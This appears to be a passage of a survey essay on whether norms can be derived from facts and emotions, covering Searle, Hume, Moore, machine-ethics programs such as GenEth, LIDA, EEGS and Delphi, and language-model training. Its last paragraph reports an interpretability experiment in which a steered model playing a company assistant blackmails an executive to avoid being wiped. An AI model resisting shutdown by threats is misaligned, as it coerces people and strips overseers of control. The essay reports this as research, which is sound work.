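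John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, claimed to have found such a connection in promising. His derivation has five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith that he hereby promises to pay him five dollars.
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle gets from Jones's words to a promise by adding only facts about English and the occasion, for example that Jones is conscious, serious and not acting in a play. Promising is, by definition, placing oneself under an obligation. The last two steps hold "other things being equal", because something else might cancel or outweigh the obligation. If Searle is right, we can reason in the same way from the man's words, "I promise not to tell anyone", to the conclusion that he ought to have kept quiet, without any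 moral premise.

Thomson and Thomson attacked the last two steps in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*. As Pigden explains their objection, we can't know that other things are equal without judging that Jones has no more important duty, such as saving a relative from destitution with the same money, and that judgment is a moral premise. Searle had already prepared two answers. The first is that there is nothing to judge if nobody has a reason why Jones shouldn't pay. If critics reject this, he can move the condition into the conclusion, which then says that, other things being equal, Jones ought to pay. This conclusion is still an "ought", and Pigden agrees that it survives the Thomsons' objection.

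R. M. Hare had a more damaging objection, which Pigden develops with two historical examples. The first is William Godwin, a radical philosopher of the 1790s who didn't think that promises created duties. He reasoned that if he had promised to do something right, he ought to do it anyway, and if he had promised to do something wrong, the promise was no excuse. His view is eccentric, but he understood what a promise was, so the link between promising and what people ought to do can't be true just by definition.

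The other example is a duel. Lord Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of deceiving the country, and Wellington challenged him. By the rules of duelling, Winchelsea had to fight or apologise. An argument just like Searle's leads from the words of Wellington's challenge to the conclusion that Winchelsea ought to fight or apologise. Yet many people at the time understood the rules of duelling and considered it barbaric. The argument shows only what Winchelsea ought to do according to those rules. Likewise, Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising, but we need a further moral premise to conclude that he ought to follow them.

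Searle replies that the cases differ, because nobody can have an obligation without in some sense accepting it, and Winchelsea hadn't accepted this one. Pigden answers that people throughout history have believed they had obligations to parents and kings that they never agreed to. Searle also distinguishes questions inside an institution from questions about it. Inside the institution of promising, asking whether one ought to keep promises is like asking whether triangles have three sides. But Godwin was asking whether anyone should accept the institution at all, which the definition of a promise can't settle.

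Hare's objection also applies to Saariluoma's forms of life. If a family has a rule of silence, it follows from facts about the family that its rules forbid the daughter to talk to the police about her violent relative. A machine could infer this from a record of whom the family praises and blames, but neither the record nor the inference would show that she ought to keep silent.

### Wellbeing and Moore's open question

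Naturalists in ethics think moral facts are part of the natural world, and some of them regard facts about wellbeing as already evaluative. On this view, "lung cancer ruins people's health" is an evaluative statement, unlike "lung cancer is rare in children", because anyone who understands it knows that something bad has happened to the patients. The smoking argument would then already have a value in its premises. This view would suit Saariluoma, who treats valence as a measure of how good or bad a situation is.

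It might have suited Hume too. Pigden points out that Hume defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and thought people had a duty to do something if neglecting it would arouse a certain kind of displeasure. Since people disapprove of breaking promises, it followed that they ought to keep them. Hume denied that logic alone could derive an "ought" from facts, but he derived one from facts about feelings with the help of definitions, so his position is much closer to Saariluoma's than Saariluoma realises.

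Pigden thinks the definitions are wrong, because a well-informed and impartial spectator could conceivably approve of something that isn't a virtue. His objection resembles the open question argument, which the English philosopher G. E. Moore made famous in *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to Verbeek's reconstruction in *Moore's Open Question Argument*, if "good" simply meant "pleasurable", anyone who asked whether a pleasurable thing was good would show that they didn't understand the word. But the question makes sense, as when we ask whether the man's enjoyment of telling the secret was good. Moore thought the same was true of every proposed definition. Shackel (2021) describes the larger argument as one of elimination, in which "good" must be complex, meaningless or simple, and Moore tries to rule out the first two.

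Both of Saariluoma's papers mistakenly list Moore as a supporter of emotivism, alongside A. J. Ayer. Emotivists think that moral statements express feelings and aren't true or false, whereas Moore thought they expressed beliefs about a real property that natural science couldn't describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* classes him as a non-naturalist realist. Late in life he briefly conceded that emotivism might be true, but he returned to his old view. The error matters because Moore's argument counts against Saariluoma's model. If a program establishes that a leak caused pain, Moore would say it is still an open question whether the leak was bad.

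Naturalists reasonably reply that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People who knew what "water" meant could once ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out that it was. Badness might similarly turn out to be suffering. But chemists could test a sample of water, while people who disagree about whether suffering is all that matters have no agreed sample of badness to examine.

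Even if a naturalist is right that pain is bad for whoever feels it, that alone doesn't establish a norm. When someone else gets the job the friend applied for, this is bad for her and may hurt more than the gossip did, but the successful applicant has done nothing forbidden. We also need to know which harms people may cause, and we can't determine that from the degree of pain.

### Norms from a fair procedure

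Constructivists think a norm is valid because people would accept it under a fair procedure, so they don't look for the "ought" in a word's meaning or in a natural fact. Habermas's test is one version of this idea. Constructivism gives Saariluoma his best reply, since his model already includes social discourse, which on this view can justify a norm as well as spread it.

The procedure has to be fair, however, and fairness is a value. A group's acceptance of a rule does not by itself show that the rule is valid. To conclude that it is, a constructivist also needs the principle that people ought to follow rules that everyone affected could accept after a fair discussion. This principle is an "ought" that the constructivist assumes before the discussion begins.

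Constructivists can answer that the principle isn't just another opinion, because people already rely on it when they offer each other reasons. When the man defends himself to his friends, he treats them as people whose agreement matters. This answer is plausible for people who want to persuade one another, but it is less clear why the principle should bind someone who would rather get his way by threats.

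Even if the constructivists are right, this reply makes Saariluoma's main argument unnecessary, because a fair discussion would justify a norm whether emotion and cognition are opposed, work together or are the same thing.

### Starting values for machines

Saariluoma's conclusion about machines could still be true even though his argument against Hume fails. He reasons that since people create ethical thoughts despite Hume's guillotine, machines must be able to do so with more autonomy too. This doesn't follow, because people can do many things that machines can't. But strong ethical AI only has to generate new ethical rules from data. Hume's remark rules out deriving an "ought" from facts alone, so a machine that starts with a value can still combine it with facts to reach a new norm.

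People also start with values. Hume lists benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children among the instincts people are born with.

In Saariluoma's proposal, the starting value comes from data about human feelings. Suppose researchers record that 40 out of 50 people were distressed when a friend passed on their news. A program could store this fact without ever recommending anything. Its designer must also tell it how to treat distress, for instance by counting each case as −1 and instructing it to look for rules that raise the total. The minus sign and that instruction together serve as the premise "people ought not to cause distress". The program might then use sound reasoning to reach a rule nobody had thought of, such as the one against passing on two harmless facts that together reveal a secret.

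Saariluoma sees a further difficulty in that facts are true or false, while actions can be obligatory, forbidden or allowed. He thinks this matters for machines that work with binary facts. But a blood group has four possible values and is still a fact. A computer can store "forbidden" as easily as "type O", so the difficulty is in deciding which actions to forbid.

A norm that a machine derives in this way has only as much authority as its starting value. If the designer measures distress by counting complaints, the program may recommend hiding leaks more carefully, because people don't complain about leaks they never hear of. If the program weights everyone's distress equally, it will also count the family's distress when the daughter talks to the police, and it might advise her to keep quiet if she has enough relatives. Both recommendations could follow without error from the data and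 the instructions.

Hume wouldn't have accepted such data without sorting it first. He thought a feeling was moral only when it came from considering a person's character in general, apart from one's own interests, and he noticed that people rarely manage this with their enemies. Saariluoma defines valence from the individual's point of view, so his records would mix moral disapproval with envy, embarrassment and annoyance at being caught. Someone would have to decide which reactions are moral, and they couldn't do that just by collecting more reactions.

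Saariluoma requires that people discuss the machine's proposals. This could help, because a fair discussion could expose a bad starting value, and a rule that people still accepted afterwards would have some authority of its own. If people defer to the program instead, the rule's authority still comes from whoever decided what to count as −1.

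## Machines built with emotions, appraisals and norms

A program that forms norms needs some way to count things as good or bad. Some designers have used variables with names like "anger" and "mood", and formulas that raise or lower them as events occur. Whether such a variable could ever be a real feeling is a separate question. Each of these programs covers part of the process by which experience leads to norms, and a program with no emotions is a useful comparison.

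### GenEth and the verdicts of ethicists

Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson argue in *GenEth* (2014) that autonomous machines should follow explicit ethical principles on which ethicists agree. Their program, also called GenEth, works out such principles through a dialogue with ethicists.

The ethicists describe a dilemma as a choice between two actions. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), each ethical feature of the situation, such as possible harm to a patient, creates a duty to minimise or maximise it. The ethicists score how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and say which action is better. GenEth then subtracts one action's scores from the other's and searches for a rule that fits all the verdicts.

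Suppose the scores run from −2 to 2, and the ethicists consider two of the man's secrets, one about the woman who drinks while looking after a baby and the other about his friend losing a job. The table shows the score for telling minus the score for keeping quiet.

| Whom he might tell | Preventing harm | Keeping confidences | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby's parents | 2 − (−2) = 4 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Tell |
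| A colleague who may know of a vacancy | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Keep quiet |

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) explains that GenEth first sets the minimum difference for each duty as low as possible, then raises some of the minimums. At the lowest setting, telling would be preferable in both cases. If GenEth raises the minimum for preventing harm to 2, telling the parents is still preferable, but telling the colleague isn't.

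The rule also has to make silence about the job preferable, so it needs an alternative condition. For example, an action could be preferable if it keeps confidences better and is at most 1 point worse at preventing harm. A machine can use the finished rule to rank its actions in cases the ethicists never saw.

This method can work with very few examples. For MedEthEx, an earlier system for medical dilemmas, Anderson, Anderson and Armen used a type of dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties. The program needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the rest. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a related system, EthEl, which mainly reminds elderly patients to take their medication. The Andersons checked GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, in which ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about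 88 per cent.

GenEth derives a general rule from single cases, as the girl does when she works out a rule about secrets from the rebukes she hears. It can also explain its choices by showing how two options compared on each duty. But the ethicists have already decided which duties matter and how badly each action violates them, and the program learns only from cases on which they agree. A later version of *GenEth* defends this restriction by saying that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That may be true of medication reminders, but the restriction leaves out the disputes in which people most need a new norm.

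### LIDA and the competition for attention

Feelings play a much larger role in LIDA, a general model of human thinking. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) explains how LIDA could make moral decisions without a special moral component. LIDA follows global workspace theory, in which many unconscious processes compete for attention and the winner's information becomes available to all the others.

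In LIDA's memory, feelings are nodes in a network, with links to people, objects, actions and situations. Each feeling node has a fixed valence, and its current activation represents the feeling's strength. LIDA works in overlapping cycles of roughly 300 milliseconds. In each cycle, it combines what it senses with what it remembers into a picture of its situation. Parts of this picture compete for attention, and feelings make a part more likely to win. The winning part then activates templates for possible actions, and feelings add to the activation of some of these templates.

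Suppose a colleague asks a LIDA-based robot about the friend who lost her job. The robot has stored a link between an earlier leak and a negative feeling, so it is more likely to attend to the memory of that leak than to, say, the colour of the colleague's shirt. This link is very close to a primary ethical schema. LIDA strengthens the link each time the memory comes to attention. Stronger feelings produce more learning, up to a point beyond which they interfere with it.

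Most of LIDA's choices take a single cycle. An unfamiliar situation can start a longer deliberation, which Wallach and colleagues model on William James's description of an argument inside one person's head. In their example, an employee wants to copy Photoshop from work onto a home computer:

1. A small program called a proposer brings the idea of copying to attention, and a timer starts.
2. Copying has an association with stealing, which retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" from memory.
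3. An objector uses this rule to stop and reset the timer.
4. A supporter replies that the employee would use the software for work, and the timer starts again.
5. If the timer runs out before another objection, LIDA carries out the proposal unless an emergency intervenes.

An objection can therefore veto a proposal, but not permanently. Proposals and objections both weaken each time they win attention, and the timer gets slightly shorter with each restart. A strong temptation can outlast a weak objection, and a deadline can force a decision while objections remain. People do give in like this, but copying the tendency into a machine entrusted with someone's secrets is questionable.

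Deliberation can also create feelings. If LIDA often applies the rule about copying software, the rule may become a node of its own, with links to negative feelings. That node then inhibits the proposal before any argument starts. This reverses the order Saariluoma describes, in which a bad feeling leads to a rule. Both directions seem plausible for people, since a child may learn to feel bad about breaking a rule that meant nothing to her at first.

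Wallach and colleagues describe much more than anyone had built. LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new postings for American sailors, but in 2010 some parts of LIDA were running and others existed only as designs. The paper reports no test of LIDA's moral deliberation, so there are no results to compare with human judgments.

LIDA also had no theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and intend, so it couldn't have distinguished the man's malicious leak from his honest mistake. That difference strongly affects how people judge such acts. Wallach and colleagues call the model morally neutral and warn that a LIDA agent might act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs.

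### EEGS and the choice of an acceptable emotion

Other programmers started from the appraisal theory of Ortony, Clore and Collins. *Towards a computational model of social norms* (Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) surveys the programs they built. Animated characters in the Oz project, for instance, judged actions by personal standards such as "do-not-cause-my-goals-to-fail". El-Nasr and colleagues built a model that needed a number for how far an action upheld or broke a norm, but they said little about how to obtain it.

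Bölöni and colleagues left emotion out of their model on the grounds that we mostly expect people to restrain its influence in social situations. They gave numerical scores to values that a culture approves of, such as dignity and politeness, and used these scores to explain why tourists fall for a flower-selling scam on the Spanish Steps in Rome.

The Ethical Emotion Generation System (EEGS) has this restraint built in. Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2020) describe it in *EEGS* as a way for robots to respond with socially acceptable emotions. Each event the program receives includes who did what to whom and a score for how good or bad the action was. The program then calculates appraisals, such as how desirable, praiseworthy and unexpected the event was, and uses them to set the intensities of ten emotions. Joy depends only on desirability, while anger also depends on blame and surprise. The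 agent's mood strengthens emotions of the same valence and weakens the others.

One event can produce several conflicting emotions. To choose between them, EEGS consults its ethical standards, each of which contains an emotion, a source, a target and a degree of approval. One might record that the robot should not show anger to John. The program averages the approvals for each emotion towards the person it is dealing with, counting disapproval as negative, and calculates:

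Score = average approval × strength of the emotion

The emotion with the highest score wins. Suppose John tells a colleague something that an EEGS robot asked him to keep to himself, and the robot's appraisals produce anger with a strength of 0.9 and distress with a strength of 0.6. In an example Ojha and colleagues give, the standards say that the robot shouldn't show anger to John (−0.8), that Paul may (0.25) and that David shouldn't (−0.5). The average is −0.35. If we assume an average approval of 0.3 for distress, the scores are:

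| Emotion | Strength | Average approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.315 |
| Distress | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The robot shows distress, although its anger is stronger. But the standards change with experience. If John keeps betraying confidences until the robot fully approves of showing him anger (1.0), the average rises to 0.25 and anger's score rises to 0.225, so the robot shows anger instead.

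This reverses the order in Saariluoma's model, where people build norms from the values that emotions supply. In EEGS, existing norms determine which emotion the robot may show. People do both. The friend, for example, may be furious with the man and still stay polite at a funeral. EEGS covers less of norm formation than its name suggests. Ojha and colleagues took the scores for actions from a survey, so the system doesn't work out for itself that passing on a secret is bad. Its standards can change, but they concern who may show which emotion to whom, and the system outputs an emotion rather than a judgment of what John did.

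The formula can also make a robot least likely to show anger when it has most reason to. Ojha and colleagues say they included the strength of the emotion so that a robot could respond angrily if someone it thought highly of tried to stab its best friend. But if the average approval of anger is negative, stronger anger lowers the score, making an angry response less likely unless the attack first changes the robot's standards.

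"Socially acceptable" is a doubtful aim too. Ojha and colleagues define it as complying with common human expectations or norms. In the family that protects its violent member, everyone might disapprove of anger towards him, and an EEGS robot that had learned their standards would hide its own anger.

### Noe and the grocery queue

EEGS deals with one agent's emotions. In *Noe*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) studied what happens when a population reacts emotionally to members who break a rule. Their 400 simulated agents move between home and a grocery store that serves eight customers at a time. They lose a point of health at every step, regain health by eating, and die if it reaches zero. Agents who have to wait can queue or push in.

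Agents who see someone push into the line respond with negative emotions, which cause shame or guilt in the offender. They respond positively to those who stay in line. The program counts compliance with a positive emotion as +1, a violation with a negative emotion as −1, and death as −500. Before acting, an agent estimates the results of each option and adjusts the estimate according to the emotions around it. An agent surrounded by hostility therefore expects worse results and is more likely to comply.

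Tzeng and colleagues compared this Noe society with three others. Agents in the obedient society always queue, and those in the anarchic society push in when they can't get food. In the sanctioning society, agents reward and punish one another directly and learn from this, but have no emotions. The table shows averages over ten runs of 3,000 steps.

| Society | Compliance with the rule | Deaths | Average health | Waiting time |
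|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always, by design | 55.3 | 79.27 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.50 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 86.26 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.00 | 8.95 |

The Noe society established the rule after about 100 steps, compared with 1,500 for the sanctioning society. Agents in the sanctioning society learned at different speeds, and the slower ones took advantage of those who already queued, many of whom died while waiting. The survivors were healthier and had shorter queues, so the figures for health and queue length make the society look better than it was.

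Tzeng and colleagues conclude that sanctions combined with emotions enforce norms better than sanctions alone. Their comparison can't quite show this, because Noe agents also consider the likely consequences of breaking or following the rule, and sanctioning agents don't. Forecasting that someone may starve could save lives even without emotions. Separating the effects of emotion and forecasting would require a fifth society whose agents forecast consequences but have no emotions.

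The designers wrote the rule about queuing and decided which emotions follow from obeying or breaking it, so only compliance emerges, although the title uses the term "norm emergence". The simulation covers part of how disapproval and guilt keep people to a norm their group already has. About 54 agents still died in a society that followed the rule almost perfectly. A different rule, such as letting the hungriest go first, might have saved some of them, but the agents could not invent one.

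### *Normative Feeling* and the evolution of mood

In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) gave simulated agents a mood but let the simulation determine what would improve it and how it would affect behaviour. Each simulation began with 100 agents sharing a food supply that grew back at a varying rate. Agents with enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited their settings with occasional random changes.

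An agent's mood depends on eight stimuli, including hunger, recent changes in energy, neighbours close to death and the punishment of others. One of the eight is a dummy stimulus with no connection to anything in the simulation, which serves as a baseline. Each stimulus has a weight, *w*, and mood has a weight for its effect on eating, *v*:

Change in mood = sum of (stimulus × *w*)

New mood = (old mood + α × change in mood) × β

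Amount eaten = usual bite + *v* × mood

Here α sets how strongly events affect mood, and β sets how much of the mood lasts. Suppose an agent has a neutral mood, a usual bite of 0.5, and α and β equal to 1. It has been losing energy, which counts as −0.6, and the weight for energy is 0.5, so its mood falls to −0.3. Evolution could produce agents that respond by eating less than usual (0.38 if *v* is 0.4) or more (0.62 if *v* is −0.4).

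Anagnou and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times under each of two conditions, for 2,000 steps each. Under competition, agents affected one another only by eating the shared food. Under punishment, each agent also looked at what the last ten agents had eaten and punished any that exceeded its personal limit. The offender lost 0.6 units of energy, and the punisher lost 0.06. Mood could also change this limit.

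Agents that only competed evolved to eat more in a bad mood. Their populations grew when food was plentiful, exhausted the supply and collapsed. When agents could punish each other, they generally evolved to eat less in a bad mood, because losing energy often meant that others were punishing them. They also ate less when they saw others being punished.

Punishment also led different populations to settle on different levels of eating, whereas competition pushed them all towards greed. Anagnou and colleagues measured the variance of the amount eaten, which shows how widely the values spread. Within populations, the average variance fell from 0.29 to 0.005 under competition and 0.076 under punishment, so agents in the same population became more alike in both conditions. The variance between populations was 0.002 under competition and 0.038 under punishment.

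To check that mood affected behaviour, Anagnou and colleagues artificially raised every agent's mood for 200 steps at a time. On average, agents in the punishment condition then ate more and punished more, although some populations reacted differently. This suggests that agents could eventually restrain one another with a signal that lowers mood, such as yelling, which would use less energy than punishing by taking energy away. Anagnou and colleagues haven't simulated such signals, and they point out that agents might evolve to ignore them or use them to scare others away from the food.

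The benefit to the group is uncertain too. Some populations with punishment avoided the collapse, but they stayed very small because punishment used so much energy. Anagnou and colleagues plotted only runs that had evolved high punishment and conserved energy, so the plots don't show how often punishment saves a population.

Anagnou and colleagues call the result a "social preference", which seems too strong a term. The agents could detect neighbours close to death, but the links the researchers emphasise concern an agent's own energy and the punishment of others. These agents resemble the man who stops passing on secrets because his friends no longer invite him to dinner. Over generations, they have learned what gets them into trouble, but nothing in the results shows that they avoid harm for its own sake.

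### What the designers decided in advance

All five designs leave important decisions to people, though not the same ones.

| System | What people supply | What the program works out | Closest human stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | Duties, scores and verdicts | A rule for ranking actions | Generalising from cases |
| LIDA, as designed | Basic feelings | Which memories and rules affect a choice | Appraisal, memory and private deliberation |
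| EEGS | Scores for actions and formulas for emotions | Which emotion to show | Appraisal and restraint |
| Noe | The rule and the emotional reactions to it | Whether to comply | Enforcement |
| *Normative Feeling* | The stimuli and the ability to punish | How mood affects eating and punishing | Social pressure |

When designers choose a program's emotions by hand, they limit what it can learn. EEGS distinguishes anger from distress, but Noe represents both anger and guilt as negative numbers. A group of Noe agents could punish someone for telling a secret, but without further programming the offender couldn't apologise and the others couldn't forgive him.

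The simulated worlds are also very small. Agents in *Normative Feeling* have a norm about a single quantity, and Noe agents have one rule about one queue. A norm about secrets would require agents to track who knows what, who promised whom, and who would mind. In Noe, everyone expresses emotions honestly and recognises them correctly, so nobody can hide guilt. The designers settled most of Saariluoma's problem of relevance when they decided what agents can detect. *Normative Feeling* leaves a little of it to evolution, which can select which of eight stimuli agents react to.

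These systems reproduce argument less than any other stage of forming norms. LIDA's proposers and objectors exchange reasons, but they are parts of a single agent, which never has to answer someone with different interests. GenEth collects ethicists' verdicts through dialogue, but the ethicists have to settle any disagreement among themselves.

Some programmers have tried to represent arguments formally. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* mentions a system that used arguments about values to resolve a dilemma involving people with diabetes, and reports Sergot's view that the method didn't work well or scale up. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) continues this research. It also describes an algorithm that learns people's preferences and combines them when a dilemma arises, which is closer to a vote than a discussion.

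A group that cannot argue has trouble finding exceptions to its rules. The friends made an exception for people in danger because the man could explain why he had told the secret. A starving Noe agent that pushes into the queue breaks the same rule as one that merely dislikes waiting, and the starving agent cannot tell the others why it pushed in.

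## Machines that learn moral judgment from people

A starving Noe agent can't explain its actions because its designers gave it no language. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text full of betrayals, excuses and quarrels about who was right. If someone asks a current model whether the man should have told his colleague about his friend's job loss, it will probably give a sensible answer with reasons, even though nobody programmed a rule about secrets into it and it has no experience of losing a friend by revealing one.

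### Stories, ratings and written principles

The model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. It gives every possible next word a probability (strictly, it works with fragments of words) and is then shown the actual word. If it gave "messages" a probability of 0.2 in the sentence "He told her secret, and she stopped answering his messages," its error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.8, the error would be about 0.22. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely. To predict such sentences well, it helps if the model represents who knew the secret, who told it and how she feels about it.

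These stories contain the action, situation and feeling that make up Saariluoma's primary ethical schema. But the events all happened to other people, and the model's prediction error measures only how well it predicts words. The error is just as large when the model fails to predict a hug as when it fails to predict tears, and the model learns equally well from novels in which people who gossip do well, so nothing at this stage gives a friend's pain a value of −1.

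Developers add preferences afterwards, often from human ratings. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described one version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked alternative answers from the model. A separate program, the reward model, then learned to give each answer a score, r, that fitted the rankings:

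P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

By this formula, raters should prefer an answer scoring 2 to one scoring 1 about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the developers adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

A child who tells a friend's secret may be rebuked, but she also sees her friend cry. The contractor who rates a model's answers reacts only to what the model has written about secrets. The model learns from approval, like the Twitter users who learned to express outrage because it earned them likes, and a contractor may approve of a flattering answer more than a true one.

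In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmfulness with written principles, which people still choose. Their model drafts an answer, criticises it by one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten version. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons replace the contractors' rankings. The model can recognise violations whether or not it has any feelings about them, as a pupil can with a school rule against chewing gum.

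| Source | What the model receives | Human counterpart | What people usually have as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Descriptions of acts, results and feelings | Hearing stories | Episodes of their own |
| Ratings | Approval or disapproval of its answers | Praise and rebukes | The sight of the person they hurt |
| Written principles | Rules for checking its answers | Instruction | A chance to dispute the rule |

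Developers also train models on tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing code that must pass a test. The model then learns from the results of its actions, but code that works and passes the test can still hurt people.

### Delphi and its 1.7 million verdicts

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model trained on moral verdicts. They started with a model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). Delphi reads a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and returns a short verdict, such as "it's bad", without giving reasons.

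Delphi coped well with added context. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tested this with 259 situations of varying complexity. Extra details always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's, and by a matching amount in 74.5 per cent of cases.

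On situations from the Norm Bank that weren't in its training data, Delphi matched the judgments of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, 92.8 per cent of the time. Two general-purpose models from OpenAI, GPT-3 and GPT-4, matched them 60.2 and 79.5 per cent of the time. The comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on judgments from the same collections. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent when it was given some examples, so its original score may have been low partly because the task didn't make clear what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

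Delphi also needed surprisingly little moral training. It reached 86.9 per cent with a thousandth of the Norm Bank, about 1,700 judgments. It had probably learned much of what it needed from ordinary text, and the judgments mainly taught it how to use that knowledge.

Members of the public soon found Delphi's weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. These verdicts are consistent, but the limit is oddly high and favours the rich. Visitors also got Delphi to endorse racism and genocide, and within days the website had a disclaimer. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Jiang and colleagues also noted that Delphi had trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red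 light when in a hurry.

Small changes in wording also affected Delphi's answers. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to produce sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of these sentences, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. They counted every disagreement as bias, but a sentence without "should" can also be a factual claim, and in some countries a false one. Delphi may therefore have confused claims about what is with claims about what ought to be.

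The training data made such confusion likely. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first Delphi paper, points out that the data combine moral judgments with medical and religious advice. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. Jiang and colleagues defend the inclusive collection by arguing that psychologists have found no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That may justify including table manners, but drinking soy milk with a soy allergy breaks neither kind of norm, because nobody will blame the drinker for making himself ill.

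By 2025, Jiang and colleagues had become more cautious about learning from verdicts alone. They write that Delphi mostly reflects educated white crowdworkers in the United States and isn't ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They now want principles to correct what a model learns from examples, and tried two ways of doing this. In one, they trained Delphi further on about 78,000 questions from the public, with answers corrected by crowdworkers. The resulting model, Delphi+, disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the sentences about human rights, down from 1.3 per cent for Delphi.

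The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, divides a situation such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts. It collects Delphi's verdict on each part, adds verdicts from explicit rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on questions designed to make Delphi fail and 2 per cent worse on ordinary ones. Unlike with Delphi, its designers can see which verdict caused a mistake.

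### Good advice and unstable answers

General-purpose models have improved much since GPT-3, and people now often like their moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, with advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice on 50 dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the columnist's. The study tested how the advice sounded to readers, and training on human ratings rewards answers that sound good.

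Other experiments test whether models are consistent. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared four models with a representative sample of Americans. The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might say "no" to both "Should I tell my friend's sister about his drinking?" and "Should I keep it from her?" A person would soon notice that these answers contradict each other.

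Maier and his co-authors traced these tendencies to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, so the tendencies don't seem to come from human writing alone. Newer versions of the models they tested already exist, and these particular errors may disappear. But the experiment shows that a single correct verdict proves little about how a model reached it. The model could have considered the friend's feelings, recalled a similar dilemma from its training text, or followed a habit of saying "no".

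*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, grades a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdict. For 1,000 moral scenarios, experts wrote over 23,000 criteria that a good answer should meet, such as mentioning a particular person's interests. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics and programming predicted its score well. But the criteria assess only the text a model writes. People often judge first and find their reasons later, and a model that learned from their writing could produce excellent reasons that did not affect its verdict.

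### Changing an emotion inside the model

Researchers can also measure and change the numbers a model computes as it processes each word. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one. For example, they averaged the model's numbers over the stories about guilt and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the result an emotion vector, and they can measure how strongly it is present in the model's numbers as it processes any other text.

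The emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller for back pain, from safe to dangerous, the vectors' response changed too. This is a little like appraisal, since the response depends on what the dose means for the person taking it.

In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two of 64 activities. Sofroniew and colleagues used these choices to rate each activity, much as chess players are rated from their games. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower. The researchers then steered the model, which means adding a vector to its internal numbers as it reads about an activity. Adding "blissful"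 raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, while adding "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. The vectors therefore influence the model's choices rather than only correlating with them.

In another experiment, the model plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from emails that an executive may be about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It can do nothing or threaten to reveal the affair. When Sofroniew and colleagues added a little of the "desperate" vector, the model blackmailed the executive in 72 per cent of runs. When they added "calm" instead, it never did. When they added a large amount of "angry", it told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over him.

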